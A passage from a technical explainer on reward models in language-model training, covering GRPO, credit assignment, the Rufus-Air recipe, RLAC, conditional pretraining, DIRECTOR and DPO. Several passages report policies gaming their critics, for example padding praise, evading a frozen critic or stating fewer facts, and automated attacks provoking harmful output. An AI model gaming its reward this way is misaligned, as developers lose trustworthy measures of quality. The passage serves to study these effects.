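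If all four samples get the same score, every deviation from the mean is zero, so every advantage is zero too. Software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The group then contributes nothing beyond the KL penalty. In the toy case, this happens to 24% of groups at the start, and to 92% if the policy gives A 98% of the time.

Such ties are common when the critic only marks answers right or wrong. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, with another language model as the judge. Before training, the policy tried each question eight times. It never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%, so almost half would have given no signal. They kept only questions that the policy solved between one and three times out of eight.

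Nearly tied scores cause a different problem. If the four samples had scored 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, their advantages would be exactly those in the table, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the gaps. A noisy critic's trivial preferences then count as much as real differences in quality. Chang and colleagues calculate that one success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the failures by 1.0 or by 0.1. In their paired test, the policy did better on held-out questions at every evaluation when they subtracted the mean but skipped the division. Its results ranged from 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 with the division.

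The division also changes the target distribution of training. In the standard objective, doubling the critic's scores is equivalent to halving $\beta$, but it leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The effective strength of the penalty varies from prompt to prompt with the spread of the scores, so the target of GRPO with a KL penalty isn't exactly $p^*$.

### One score for many tokens

GRPO gives sample B's two choices, `y` and then B, the same advantage of 0.30. The value function gave them 0.93 and −0.33, which correctly separates the good choice from the poor one. In an answer of 1,000 tokens with one wrong step, GRPO rewards or penalises the other steps along with the wrong one. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) calls this the credit-assignment bottleneck. The errors average out over many samples because useful tokens appear more often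 in good answers, but training needs more samples to identify those tokens.

One remedy is to estimate the value of each prefix directly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes VinePPO, which completes a prefix $K$ times and averages the rewards, so it needs no trained value function. In the toy case, completions of `y` would average about 1.33. VinePPO did better than PPO in its developers' tests on mathematics, but sampling nine completions at every token of a 300-token answer would add 2,700 completions.

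Another remedy is to add a process reward model's score for each step to that step's reward. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) points out the drawback that someone has to train a separate verifier on step-level labels.

Cao and colleagues avoided the labels by prompting a general language model, GPT-3.5, to pick out positive and negative phrases. Their policy, GPT-2 Large, continued film reviews, and a classifier scored the sentiment of each finished text. In their example, the review praises a film's "breathtaking visuals" but says the "story falls flat". Each token of the first phrase gets +1 and each token of the second gets −1, while the classifier's score of −2 goes to the final token. The software adds the phrase scores to the classifier's score with a weight of 0.2.

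On prompts with a negative tone, the trained policy produced positive continuations 59% of the time, compared with 43% for PPO with the final score alone. A different classifier scored the test continuations, which makes it less likely that the policy had just learned the quirks of the training classifier. But the extra scores also change what the policy is trained to maximize. Ten more tokens of praise add 2 points, so a policy can raise its reward by writing longer praise.

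Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide up the existing score instead of adding to it. A reward model based on the transformer architecture computes attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to its internal summary of the text. Chan and colleagues take the weights from the last layer, average them over the layer's parallel attention units, and rescale them to add up to 1 over the answer. If $a_t$ is the weight on token $t$, that token receives

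$$r_t = \lambda\, a_t\, r(y) + (1-\lambda)\,r(y)\,[t\text{ is the last token}],$$

where the bracket is 1 for the last token and 0 otherwise. Suppose a four-token answer scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the tokens receive 0.2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they receive 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 1.1. The reward model has already computed the attention weights, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

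Chan and colleagues prove that dividing the score among tokens by attention doesn't change which policy is best, although their proof treats the rest of an answer as fixed once the prefix is known. The result holds without that assumption, because the shares always add up to the original score. Each complete answer therefore earns the same total as before, and each policy earns the same average. It is less certain that the shares go to the right tokens. Attention indicates which tokens the reward model used, not which ones made the answer good. Every share also has the same sign as the score, so a clumsy phrase in a good answer still gets positive credit. Chan and colleagues nevertheless report faster and more stable training in three settings.

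Assigning credit to tokens is harder when several rewards apply to the same answer. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) tested instruction-following prompts with five to 13 requirements, each with its own reward. Assigning each reward mainly to the tokens that decided it, rather than spreading it evenly over all of them, raised two models' scores on IFBench, a test of checkable instructions, by 2.4 and 3.2 points. On a database task with only three rewards per prompt, the gains were 1.3 and 1.6 points.

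### Rufus-Air, a current open recipe

Rufus-Air, which Chang and colleagues at Amazon published in September 2026, combines these methods in a large model. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. Training had eight stages. The early reinforcement-learning stages used rewards that software could determine by checking mathematical answers or running unit tests, and the last used a learned reward model. They put the reward model last because a policy can exploit a learned critic more easily than a software check, and this order means the policy spends less time training against the critic.

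The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an existing open model with 8 billion parameters. In each update cycle, the policy answered each of 768 prompts five times, and GRPO used the reward model's scores to take two optimiser steps. The policy trained on eight machines with eight GPUs each, and the reward model ran on a ninth machine.

Answers had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming more useful, so the researchers added a length penalty. It lowers an overlong answer's score in proportion to its length, but only if the raw score is positive. That condition is odd for a Bradley–Terry critic, because its zero point is arbitrary. In the dataset they chose, even the answers people preferred had an average score of −4.23. The policy's own answers may have scored much higher, but the penalty didn't affect any that scored below zero.

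The results depended on the choice of prompts. Training on all the HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged the model's coding and instruction following. The researchers then removed examples with missing, empty or degenerate answers, which left 75,815 of 112,052. A second dataset, HelpSteer3, had more varied tasks, but the reward model could not score them reliably. During training on it, reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex requirements failed for a similar reason. The researchers settled on the filtered HH-RLHF prompts and discarded the dataset's answers, because GRPO trains the model on its own answers.

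They released the checkpoint from iteration 29 but don't say why they chose it. At 768 prompts per iteration, the policy had by then been trained on about 22,000 prompts, less than a third of the filtered set.

| Test | Before this stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.06 | 89.05 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.56 | 52.97 |
| IFBench | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 85.0 | 83.75 |
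| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The Arena-Hard figures are win rates against an early version of GPT-4, judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Claude took no part in the training, so these figures are better evidence than a rise in the Skywork score would be. But the researchers also tracked the Skywork score on Arena-Hard prompts during the run. If that influenced their choice of checkpoint, the final result is somewhat inflated. The gain in creative writing is large, but the model still trails the original developer's version of GLM-4.5-Air, which scores 60.3. Chang and colleagues report no run without the length penalty, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

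### Training the critic and the policy together

In Rufus-Air, the critic stays fixed while the policy changes, but some methods keep training the critic too. *ARCA* (2026) describes one, PRIME, which updates a process reward model during training using the policy's latest answers and labels for their outcomes.

RLAC, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, makes the critic an opponent. It suits tasks where an answer has to meet many requirements, such as a biography in which every fact must be true. An answer passes only if it meets all of them, which is the same as passing the one it is most likely to fail. If $R(y,c)$ is 1 when answer $y$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 otherwise, the aim is to maximise the average of $\min_c R(y,c)$. Finding that minimum by checking everything is expensive, so a critic learns to guess it:

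1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The critic reads each answer and names a specific thing that is probably wrong, such as a date of birth.
3. An external validator checks that one point.
4. If the point really is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise the policy earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. Both models train on their successes and failures, using direct preference optimisation.

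The validator prevents the critic from earning rewards with invented complaints. For code, the validator ran tests, and for biographies it was FactScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. In the biography task, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 120 people and tested it on 50 others, with eight sentences per biography.

| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Validator calls |
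|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| General reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The strongest result is the reduction in validator calls. The accuracy gain over checking every fact is small given that the test covered 50 people, and the RLAC policy's outputs also contain slightly fewer correct facts. The comparison with the reward model is less informative, because that model scores general quality and wasn't built to detect factual errors.

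Across several coding benchmarks, RLAC averaged 53.2 with one Qwen model and 56.6 with another, compared with 52.3 and 55.9 for reinforcement learning with a fixed set of tests. RLAC trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000 and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to see whether its training mattered. On biographies by the smaller Qwen3-4B, the share of correct facts was 0.825 with the frozen critic and 0.817 with the trained one. But with the frozen critic, the model learned to include fewer facts. Its correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8, while with the trained critic they rose to 21.6. In the code experiment, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

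RLAC depends heavily on its validator. When the researchers replaced FactScore's verdicts with random ones, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training. So RLAC reduces how often training has to use a trustworthy check, but it still needs one, and such checks are hard to find for creative writing or advice.

### Signs of a failing run

The first sign of falling diversity is often that several answers to one prompt start to share an opening, a structure or whole sentences. Developers also track entropy or the share of distinct word pairs. In Cao and colleagues' sentiment experiment, that share fell from 0.85 to 0.80 with both their method and ordinary PPO. Some decline is inevitable, because training is supposed to make bad answers rarer. It becomes harmful when the samples in a group are so alike that their scores tie or differ only by noise. Rising entropy can also be a warning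 sign. In the search stage of Rufus-Air, entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without a KL penalty, and a small penalty held it to 0.94.

If answers grow longer during training, the critic may be rewarding length itself. When Chang and colleagues gave a judge about ten requirements per prompt, including optional ones, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers to cover as many as possible. With only the necessary requirements, answers got shorter. But longer answers can also be better. In the coding stage of Rufus-Air, between 11% and 28% of answers hit the length limit, and after the researchers doubled the limit, both the reward and the results on an outside coding benchmark kept rising. Shrinking answers also need checking, since the policy trained against RLAC's frozen critic made fewer errors partly by stating fewer facts.

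The most serious sign is a reward that rises while held-out tests stay flat or fall. Those tests need both new prompts and a measure other than the critic. A held-out score from the same reward model, like the one Chang and colleagues tracked, can show whether what the policy learned carries over to new prompts, but it repeats the reward model's mistakes. An independent test can catch a decline, as in Wu and colleagues' code experiment, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct fell from 91.5 to 89.0 on HumanEval, a benchmark that runs the code, after training with a learned reward model.

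The run with the higher reward can even be the worse one. In the biography experiment, the policy paired with the frozen critic soon earned an average reward of about 0.81 because the critic's accusations had become easy to evade. The policy paired with the trained critic was still only at about 0.6 by round 16 because its critic kept finding real errors.

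## Putting the critic into the training loss

Fine-tuning with a critic starts from text that the policy wrote, but a critic can also score existing text, such as web pages, code or stored pairs of answers. Developers can then use the scores to change the policy's loss on that text. They can do this as early as pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

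### Weighting or removing text

Developers may split a document into segments $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as sentences or lines of code, and have the critic give each a score $r(x_i)$. The training loss on the document becomes

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ is everything before segment $i$. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Filtering sets all the weights in a document to 0 if its average score is below a threshold. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps all the text and sets $w_i = \exp(r(x_i)/\beta)$.

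In the toy case at $\beta = 1$, RWR gives A, B and C weights of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. If $q(y)$ is the share of answer $y$ in the dataset, the average loss is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\log p(y).$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the cross-entropy between $p$ and a distribution proportional to $q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. It is smallest when the two are equal, so the optimum is $p(y) \propto q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the dataset consists of samples from the reference model, $q$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}$ and the optimum is the target $p^*$ from the first section.

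| Answer | RWR weight | Optimum on samples from the reference model | Optimum on equal numbers of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.353 | 0.090 |
| B | 2.72 | 0.274 | 0.245 |
| C | 7.39 | 0.373 | 0.665 |

Large scores make RWR fragile. A dataset of 10,000 reference samples has a 63% chance of containing D, the worthless answer that the critic scores at 12. One copy of D would carry about 89% of the total weight. If the dataset doesn't contain D, the critic's error does no harm.

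Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) subtracts a value estimate from each score before taking the exponential, so a segment gets extra weight only if it scores better than expected. The policy learns these estimates through an additional output layer during the same training run.

RWR and AWR never give text a negative weight. A weight of −1 on bad text would turn its loss into $\log p$, which an optimiser can lower without limit. Unlikelihood training avoids this by using a different penalty for segments below the threshold:

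$$L = -\sum_{\text{good } i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\text{bad } i}\,\sum_j \log\big(1 - p(x_{i,j} \mid \text{prefix})\big),$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is token $j$ of segment $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the critic marks A as bad, the penalty on `x` is −log 0.3 = 1.20 at the token's original probability of 0.7. It falls to 0.11 when the probability reaches 0.1, and it can't go below zero. The drawback is that the penalty applies to every token in a bad segment. An insult contains mostly ordinary words, and the policy learns to avoid those too.

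### Control tokens

Control-token training, also called conditional training, keeps the ordinary loss and changes the text. The software puts a "good" token before each segment that meets the threshold and a "bad" token before each of the rest. The policy learns to predict the labelled text:

$$L = -\log p(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, \dots, c_n, x_n),$$

where $c_i$ is the token for segment $i$. To generate an answer, the software puts the good token at the start and prevents the policy from producing the bad one.

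By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy then writes text with probability

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{good})}.$$

Filtering finished answers at the same threshold also gives this distribution, and training on filtered data leads to it too. The practical difference is that the control-token policy also trains on bad text, so it can learn grammar and facts from it without imitating it by default. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats alignment in general as this kind of conditioning. The target $p^*$ fits that description because it multiplies a reference probability by a factor that depends on the evidence about preferences.

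### Five objectives compared

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is the classic comparison of these losses. It compares filtering, control tokens, unlikelihood, RWR, AWR and the ordinary loss on models with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. These models are tiny by current standards, but few later studies compare so many losses under the same conditions.

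The models had three tasks. The first was to avoid offensive text, and the critic was Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments. The second was to avoid personal information such as names and phone numbers, which the researchers detected with fixed patterns and a learned name recogniser. The third was to write Python that follows the PEP8 style guide. A rule-based program checked the style, so that task didn't involve a critic in the sense used here.

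The researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same tools that had scored the training data. The average toxicity was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with control tokens, nearly 13 times lower. The score was still falling at the end of training. They used the KL divergence from GPT-3, or from a related code model for Python, as a rough measure of general ability.

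| Objective | Effect on unwanted text | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | Largest reduction in toxicity, and second to filtering on code style | Best overall trade-off |
| Filtering | Best or second best on every task | Large loss on personal information and code |
| Unlikelihood | Large reduction in toxicity, small reductions elsewhere | Low accuracy on a reading test after toxicity training |
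| RWR and AWR | Small reductions | Significant loss |

Using the training critic for the final test could exaggerate the gains. The risk is smaller than in fine-tuning, because the policy never searched for text that the critic overrates. But if Detoxify misses a kind of insult, the training labels and the test contain the same error.

RWR's poor result may be due more to the chosen settings than to the method. On the toxicity task, scores ran from −1 to 0 and $\beta$ was 1, so even a sentence that Detoxify scored as certainly toxic kept 37% of the weight of a clean one. On the personal-information task, $\beta$ was 10 and the score was minus the number of detected items per character. A 100-character sentence with two items would get a weight of 0.998, which makes RWR almost identical to ordinary training. With control tokens, one item was enough to mark a sentence as bad. The researchers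 chose $\beta$ based on both unwanted text and general ability, so stronger weighting may have damaged the model more.

Control tokens worked much better on sentences than on whole documents. They slightly reduced the diversity of the output but gave slightly higher accuracy on the reading test than ordinary training. They did less well on HumanEval, where only filtering matched ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts per problem.

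Another language model tested the models against deliberate attacks by writing prompts meant to provoke bad output and improving them over ten rounds. Control tokens and filtering were generally the most robust, though unlikelihood training did best on toxicity and worst on personal information. The attacks on every method were still becoming more effective after ten rounds.

### Feedback from the start or later

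Korbak and colleagues also tested whether a developer could introduce the critic partway through training. For the personal-information task, they took partly trained ordinary models and trained them on the remaining text with control tokens.

| When control tokens were in use | Unwanted-text score |
|---|---|
| Throughout training | 0.0013 |
| Last half, about 1.66 billion tokens | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth, about 330 million tokens | 0.0023 |

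The model trained with control tokens throughout was also harder to attack. Ten rounds of attacks brought its score to the level that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

These results don't isolate the effect of starting early, because the models that started later also trained on less labelled text. Adding new tokens to an existing model caused a setback that lasted about 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shortest run. The comparison also leaves out the policy-gradient methods from the previous section. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but dropped it because its results weren't competitive.

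### Larger models

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, about 14 times the parameters and 180 times the tokens of the earlier study. Two critics scored the training text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers kept the higher score. They then tested several ways to use the scores.

The test measured how often a model complied with harmful requests. All the models had near-zero rates after ordinary safety training, so the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics and tested them again. Harmless fine-tuning like this often weakens safety training.

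| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus moderately unsafe text, rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| Plus educational material about those harms | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe on this test, although it had been one of the better methods in 2023. The two tests measure different things. A model that has seen little offensive text will rarely produce it unprompted, but may not recognise that it should refuse a harmful request.

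Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text. During generation, the software discards the half of the candidate continuations after which the model is most likely to produce the tag, so the model has in effect learned to act as its own safety critic. With tags added to the other changes, the success rate of harmful requests fell to about 8%, and the changes to the data had little effect on standard benchmarks.

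A model trained with the tags only in fine-tuning had a rate of about 30%. Comparing it with the model that had tags in pretraining probably overstates the benefit of starting early, because the second model seems also to have been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and educational material. Those changes had already lowered the rate to 20%, so the tags can't account for the whole difference.

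*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested timing directly, using the same size of model and amount of text. The rewritten text, refusals and tags were introduced at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Starting immediately was usually best when the tags guided generation, but with ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% often produced the safest model. A model trained only on safe text was the least safe before instruction tuning.

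That result qualifies the case for using feedback from the start, but it doesn't show that a critic can be introduced later. In the delayed runs, the first phase contained only text the critic had rated safe, so the critic was already filtering the data. The runs also contained different amounts of rewritten text, although more of it didn't consistently make a model safer. Average benchmark accuracy was highest, at 37.2%, when all the changes began immediately, compared with 35.6% when they began at the 60% mark.

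The main finding about control tokens has therefore held up moderately well. Tagging still helped at a much larger scale, but filtering gave mixed results, and the best starting point depended on how the model generates text. Work on still larger models mostly addresses quality or knowledge rather than harmful requests. *Introspective X Training* (2026) uses text-quality tags with a 7.5-billion-parameter model and in continued training of a 12-billion-parameter model. According to its title, conditioning on feedback improves scaling at every stage of training.

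*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels documents with their web source, which requires no critic. Starting generation with the address of English Wikipedia made the output less toxic for models trained with and without these labels, and the reduction was larger for the model trained with them. This simpler method is a useful baseline for judging a critic's labels when the goal is cleaner text.

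Filtering looks more promising for removing dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens gives a better trade-off than removing whole documents, and that the method becomes more effective as models grow. The method also works with imperfect labels and resists attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. But the classifier identifies text related to a dangerous subject, which isn't the same as text that gives the model a dangerous ability. The paper recommends using other safeguards as well.

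Scoring a pretraining dataset can require a lot of compute. As a rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much compute as reading it with a model of the same size, so a critic as large as the policy adds about a third to the compute needed for training. Korbak and colleagues call this overhead low because the critic can be much smaller than the policy, but in *Safety Pretraining* one critic was about four times as large as the policy. If it read all 600 billion tokens, scoring took about 1.4 times as much compute as training. Developers can store the scores and reuse them for other models.

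### A classifier on shared weights

The warning tags turn a language model into a critic by adding words to its vocabulary. A more direct method is to give the model a second output layer and train it as a classifier. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, did this with the combined loss

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \gamma L_{\text{class}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary language-model loss on unlabelled text. The second is a classification loss on text that people have labelled good or bad. Training alternates between batches of the two kinds, and both terms change the shared weights. The coefficient $\gamma$ scales the classification term.

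During generation, the new layer estimates for every possible next token whether the text would still be good. The software combines the two layers by

$$p(t \mid s) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(t \mid s)\;P_{\text{class}}(\text{good} \mid st)^{\gamma}.$$

Suppose the classifier gives `x` a 10% chance of being good and `y` a 90% chance. At $\gamma = 1$, the products are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the model starts with `y` 79% of the time. At $\gamma = 5$, it almost always does. Training and generation can use different values of $\gamma$, and in the safety experiment the best values were 0.2 for training and 5 for generation.

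Unlike FUDGE, DIRECTOR scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. Arora and colleagues tested both on a 400-million-parameter chatbot that received toxic messages. The quality score in the table measures word overlap with human replies in ordinary conversations.

| Method | Replies classified as safe | Quality score | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 60.7% | 0.159 | 0.23 |
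| Choosing among finished replies | 74.6% | 0.153 | 0.25 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 0.154 | 1.99 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.156 | 0.32 |

The same classifier chose among the finished replies and judged the results, which should have helped the selection method, but DIRECTOR still did much better. People rated 107 of 150 DIRECTOR replies as safe (71%), compared with 54 of 150 from the ordinary chatbot (36%). This improvement was about as large as the classifier had indicated, although people rated both models as less safe than the classifier had.

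With the shared weights frozen and only the new layer trained, 77.5% of replies were safe. Training the whole network on both tasks was therefore important, though it also made the model slightly worse at predicting text. Another weakness is that each labelled token trains only one of the classifier's many outputs, because the dataset doesn't include the label a different token would have received. Training the other outputs towards a neutral 0.5 raised the share of safe replies to 93.3%.

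DIRECTOR and unlikelihood training can both learn from bad examples. On a task to reduce repetition, DIRECTOR did better than unlikelihood applied token by token, but slightly worse than a version of unlikelihood that penalises repetition in the policy's own samples. Some of DIRECTOR's improvement came from writing shorter text. On a combined repetition score, where lower is better, the ordinary model scored 74.8 and one version of DIRECTOR scored 23.3, but that version's score rose to 36.0 when it had to write about as much as the ordinary model.

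### Gradients through the critic

The losses so far treat the critic's scores as fixed numbers. In principle, the optimiser could also use the critic's gradient, which indicates how to change the input to raise the score. Adding $-r(x)$ to the loss on a given text has no effect on training, because neither the text nor its score depends on the policy's weights, so the critic's input has to be something the policy produces.

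Sampled tokens don't pass the gradient back, which is why policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of whole answers instead. The alternative is a continuous relaxation, which replaces each token by a blend. Inside a neural network, every token $v$ is represented by a list of numbers $e_v$, its embedding. The software can give the critic the average embedding

$$\bar e_t = \sum_v p(v \mid \text{prefix})\,e_v$$

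at each position $t$, and minimise

$$L = -\log p(x) - \lambda\, r(\bar e_1, \dots, \bar e_T),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the critic's term. The average changes smoothly with the policy's probabilities, so the gradient can pass from the critic's score back to the policy's weights.

No real text contains a token that is 70% `x` and 30% `y`, and the critic was not trained to score such blends sensibly. Suppose the critic gives `x` a score of 0 and `y` a score of 1.33, but gives an equal blend a score of 3. The optimiser will push the policy towards choosing each token half the time, even though real samples from that policy will average only 0.67. Even without blends, gradients lead the optimiser to inputs that the critic overrates.

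Developers can add random noise to the probabilities and sharpen them until each blend is close to a single token, but the gradient then varies more from one sample to the next. They can also have the critic score real tokens and use the blend only to compute the gradient, but the result is no longer the true gradient of the objective.

There are practical costs too. Passing a gradient back through a frozen critic takes about as much computation as computing the score, so the critic's work roughly doubles, and the software has to keep the critic's intermediate results in memory. The policy and critic also need compatible vocabularies. A critic available only through an API can't supply gradients at all. (Detectors that read the policy's internal activations, including some deception detectors, don't need a relaxation, because activations are already continuous.)

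A more cautious approach keeps the policy's sampled answers and uses the critic's gradient to work out how much credit each token should get, so the critic never has to score a blend of tokens. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) compares this method with ordinary GRPO, using Llama and Qwen policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

### DPO and the implicit critic

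DPO removes the separate critic. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the target $p^*$ and rearranged its formula to give the score:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The term $Z$ is impractical to compute, but $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between their scores. Putting the rest of the formula into the usual loss for training a reward model gives

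$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer. The software can compute this from a stored pair of answers, the policy and the reference model. It doesn't have to train a reward model or draw new samples during training.

The policy now contains the critic. The policy's implicit score for an answer is $\beta \log(p(y)/p_{\text{ref}}(y))$. At the toy target, the implicit scores of A, B and C are −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32. Adding $\log Z = 0.68$ to each gives back the original scores of 0, 1 and 2.

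Before training, every implicit score is zero, so a pair in which C beats B has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. The optimiser makes C more likely relative to B. If the judge prefers C in 73% of such pairs, as the original scores predict, the average gradient reaches zero when the implicit scores differ by 1. If the judge always prefers C, the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes.

The loss also controls only relative changes. Suppose the dataset compares B with C but never includes A. Training could lower C's probability from 0.1 to 0.08 and B's from 0.2 to 0.059. The difference between their implicit scores would be 1, as it is at the target, but A's probability would rise to 0.86 and the mean score would fall from 0.4 to 0.22. Pairs that include A would prevent this.

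As in reward-model training, each pair affects the model less as the preferred response's score rises above the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text. They report that, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or improved the quality of summaries and single-turn replies.

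DPO's simplicity depends on having suitable pairs of answers. Ideally, the reference model generates both answers in each pair. When it doesn't, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training it on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. A developer who also wants to filter new answers or check the result independently still needs another critic.

### What becomes harder to change

A critic in the loss scores only the text in the dataset. It can label an insult on a web page, but it won't correct a false claim that the policy later generates. Fine-tuning on the policy's own samples can expose such errors.

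A policy trained on a critic's scores also learns the critic's mistakes. When Maini and colleagues tried several language models as critics, the Llama models often gave scores of 4 or 5 to text that human reviewers and a stronger model scored 0, so the researchers chose a different model. Training on the Llama scores would have taught the policy to treat harmless subjects as dangerous. The researchers also took the higher of two critics' scores, which catches more harmful text but combines the false alarms of both.

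A developer can correct such a mistake in a filter by replacing the critic, but with a critic in the loss, the developer also has to score the text again and retrain the model. Some designs allow limited adjustments without retraining, such as changing DIRECTOR's $\gamma$ during generation or discarding more or fewer of the continuations that seem likely to produce a warning tag. These adjustments don't change what the model learned to count as bad. Continued training may be enough to introduce new labels. In *Introspective X Training*, the larger model had already trained on at least 12 trillion tokens, and continued training added at most about 34 billion, or less than 0.3%.

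## Comparing cost and quality with the same critic

Best-of-n and fine-tuning can use the same critic to reach similar answers. Best-of-n adds computation to every request, while fine-tuning adds it once, so which method uses less in total depends mainly on how many answers the policy will generate before the critic changes.

### Counting operations

A model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, for each token it reads or writes. Training on a token takes about six, because computing the gradient takes roughly twice the work of the forward pass. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses two operations per parameter for generation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses six for training models in which every parameter is active for every token.

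Suppose the policy and the critic each have 8 billion parameters, answers are 500 tokens long, and the computation for prompts is ignored. Writing one answer takes 2 × 8 billion × 500 = 8 × 10¹² operations, and the critic needs the same amount to read it. Best-of-16 requires writing and reading 16 answers, which takes 2.56 × 10¹⁴ operations per request. That is 32 times as many as writing one answer without the critic, or 2.48 × 10¹⁴ extra operations.

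The alternative is a GRPO run on 100,000 prompts with eight samples each.

| Step | Operations per sample |
|---|---|
| The policy writes the sample | 0.8 × 10¹³ |
| The critic scores it | 0.8 × 10¹³ |
| The reference model computes its probability for the KL penalty | 0.8 × 10¹³ |
| The policy trains on it | 2.4 × 10¹³ |
| Total | 4.8 × 10¹³ |

The 800,000 samples take 3.84 × 10¹⁹ operations. The extra computation for best-of-16 adds up to the same amount after about 155,000 answers. Beyond that, training uses less computation overall, if one answer from the trained policy is as good as the best of 16 from the original.

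With equal model sizes and $S$ training samples, the break-even number of answers is

$$M = \frac{6S}{2n-1}.$$

Answer length and model size cancel out. A PPO value function as large as the policy would raise the figure to 258,000. A 70-billion-parameter critic would lower it to 71,000, because best-of-16 calls the critic 16 times per request.

The formula should use the $n$ that matches the trained policy's quality. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) calls this the exchange rate. In the toy case, the target distribution at $\beta = 1$ has a mean score of 1.02, and it takes four draws to do at least as well. At $\beta = 0.5$ the mean score is 1.62, which takes about ten. For training runs of the same size, the break-even points would be 686,000 and 253,000 answers. More effective training therefore breaks even after fewer answers, as long as the critic's scores reflect real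 quality.

A steering critic that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass doubles the computation per answer, so the computation it adds would equal that of the GRPO training run after 4.8 million answers. If the critic has to score ten candidates separately at each token, the figure is 480,000. Using the critic in a loss term on 800,000 existing texts of the same length takes 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, a third less than GRPO, because the policy doesn't have to write the texts and there is no reference model.

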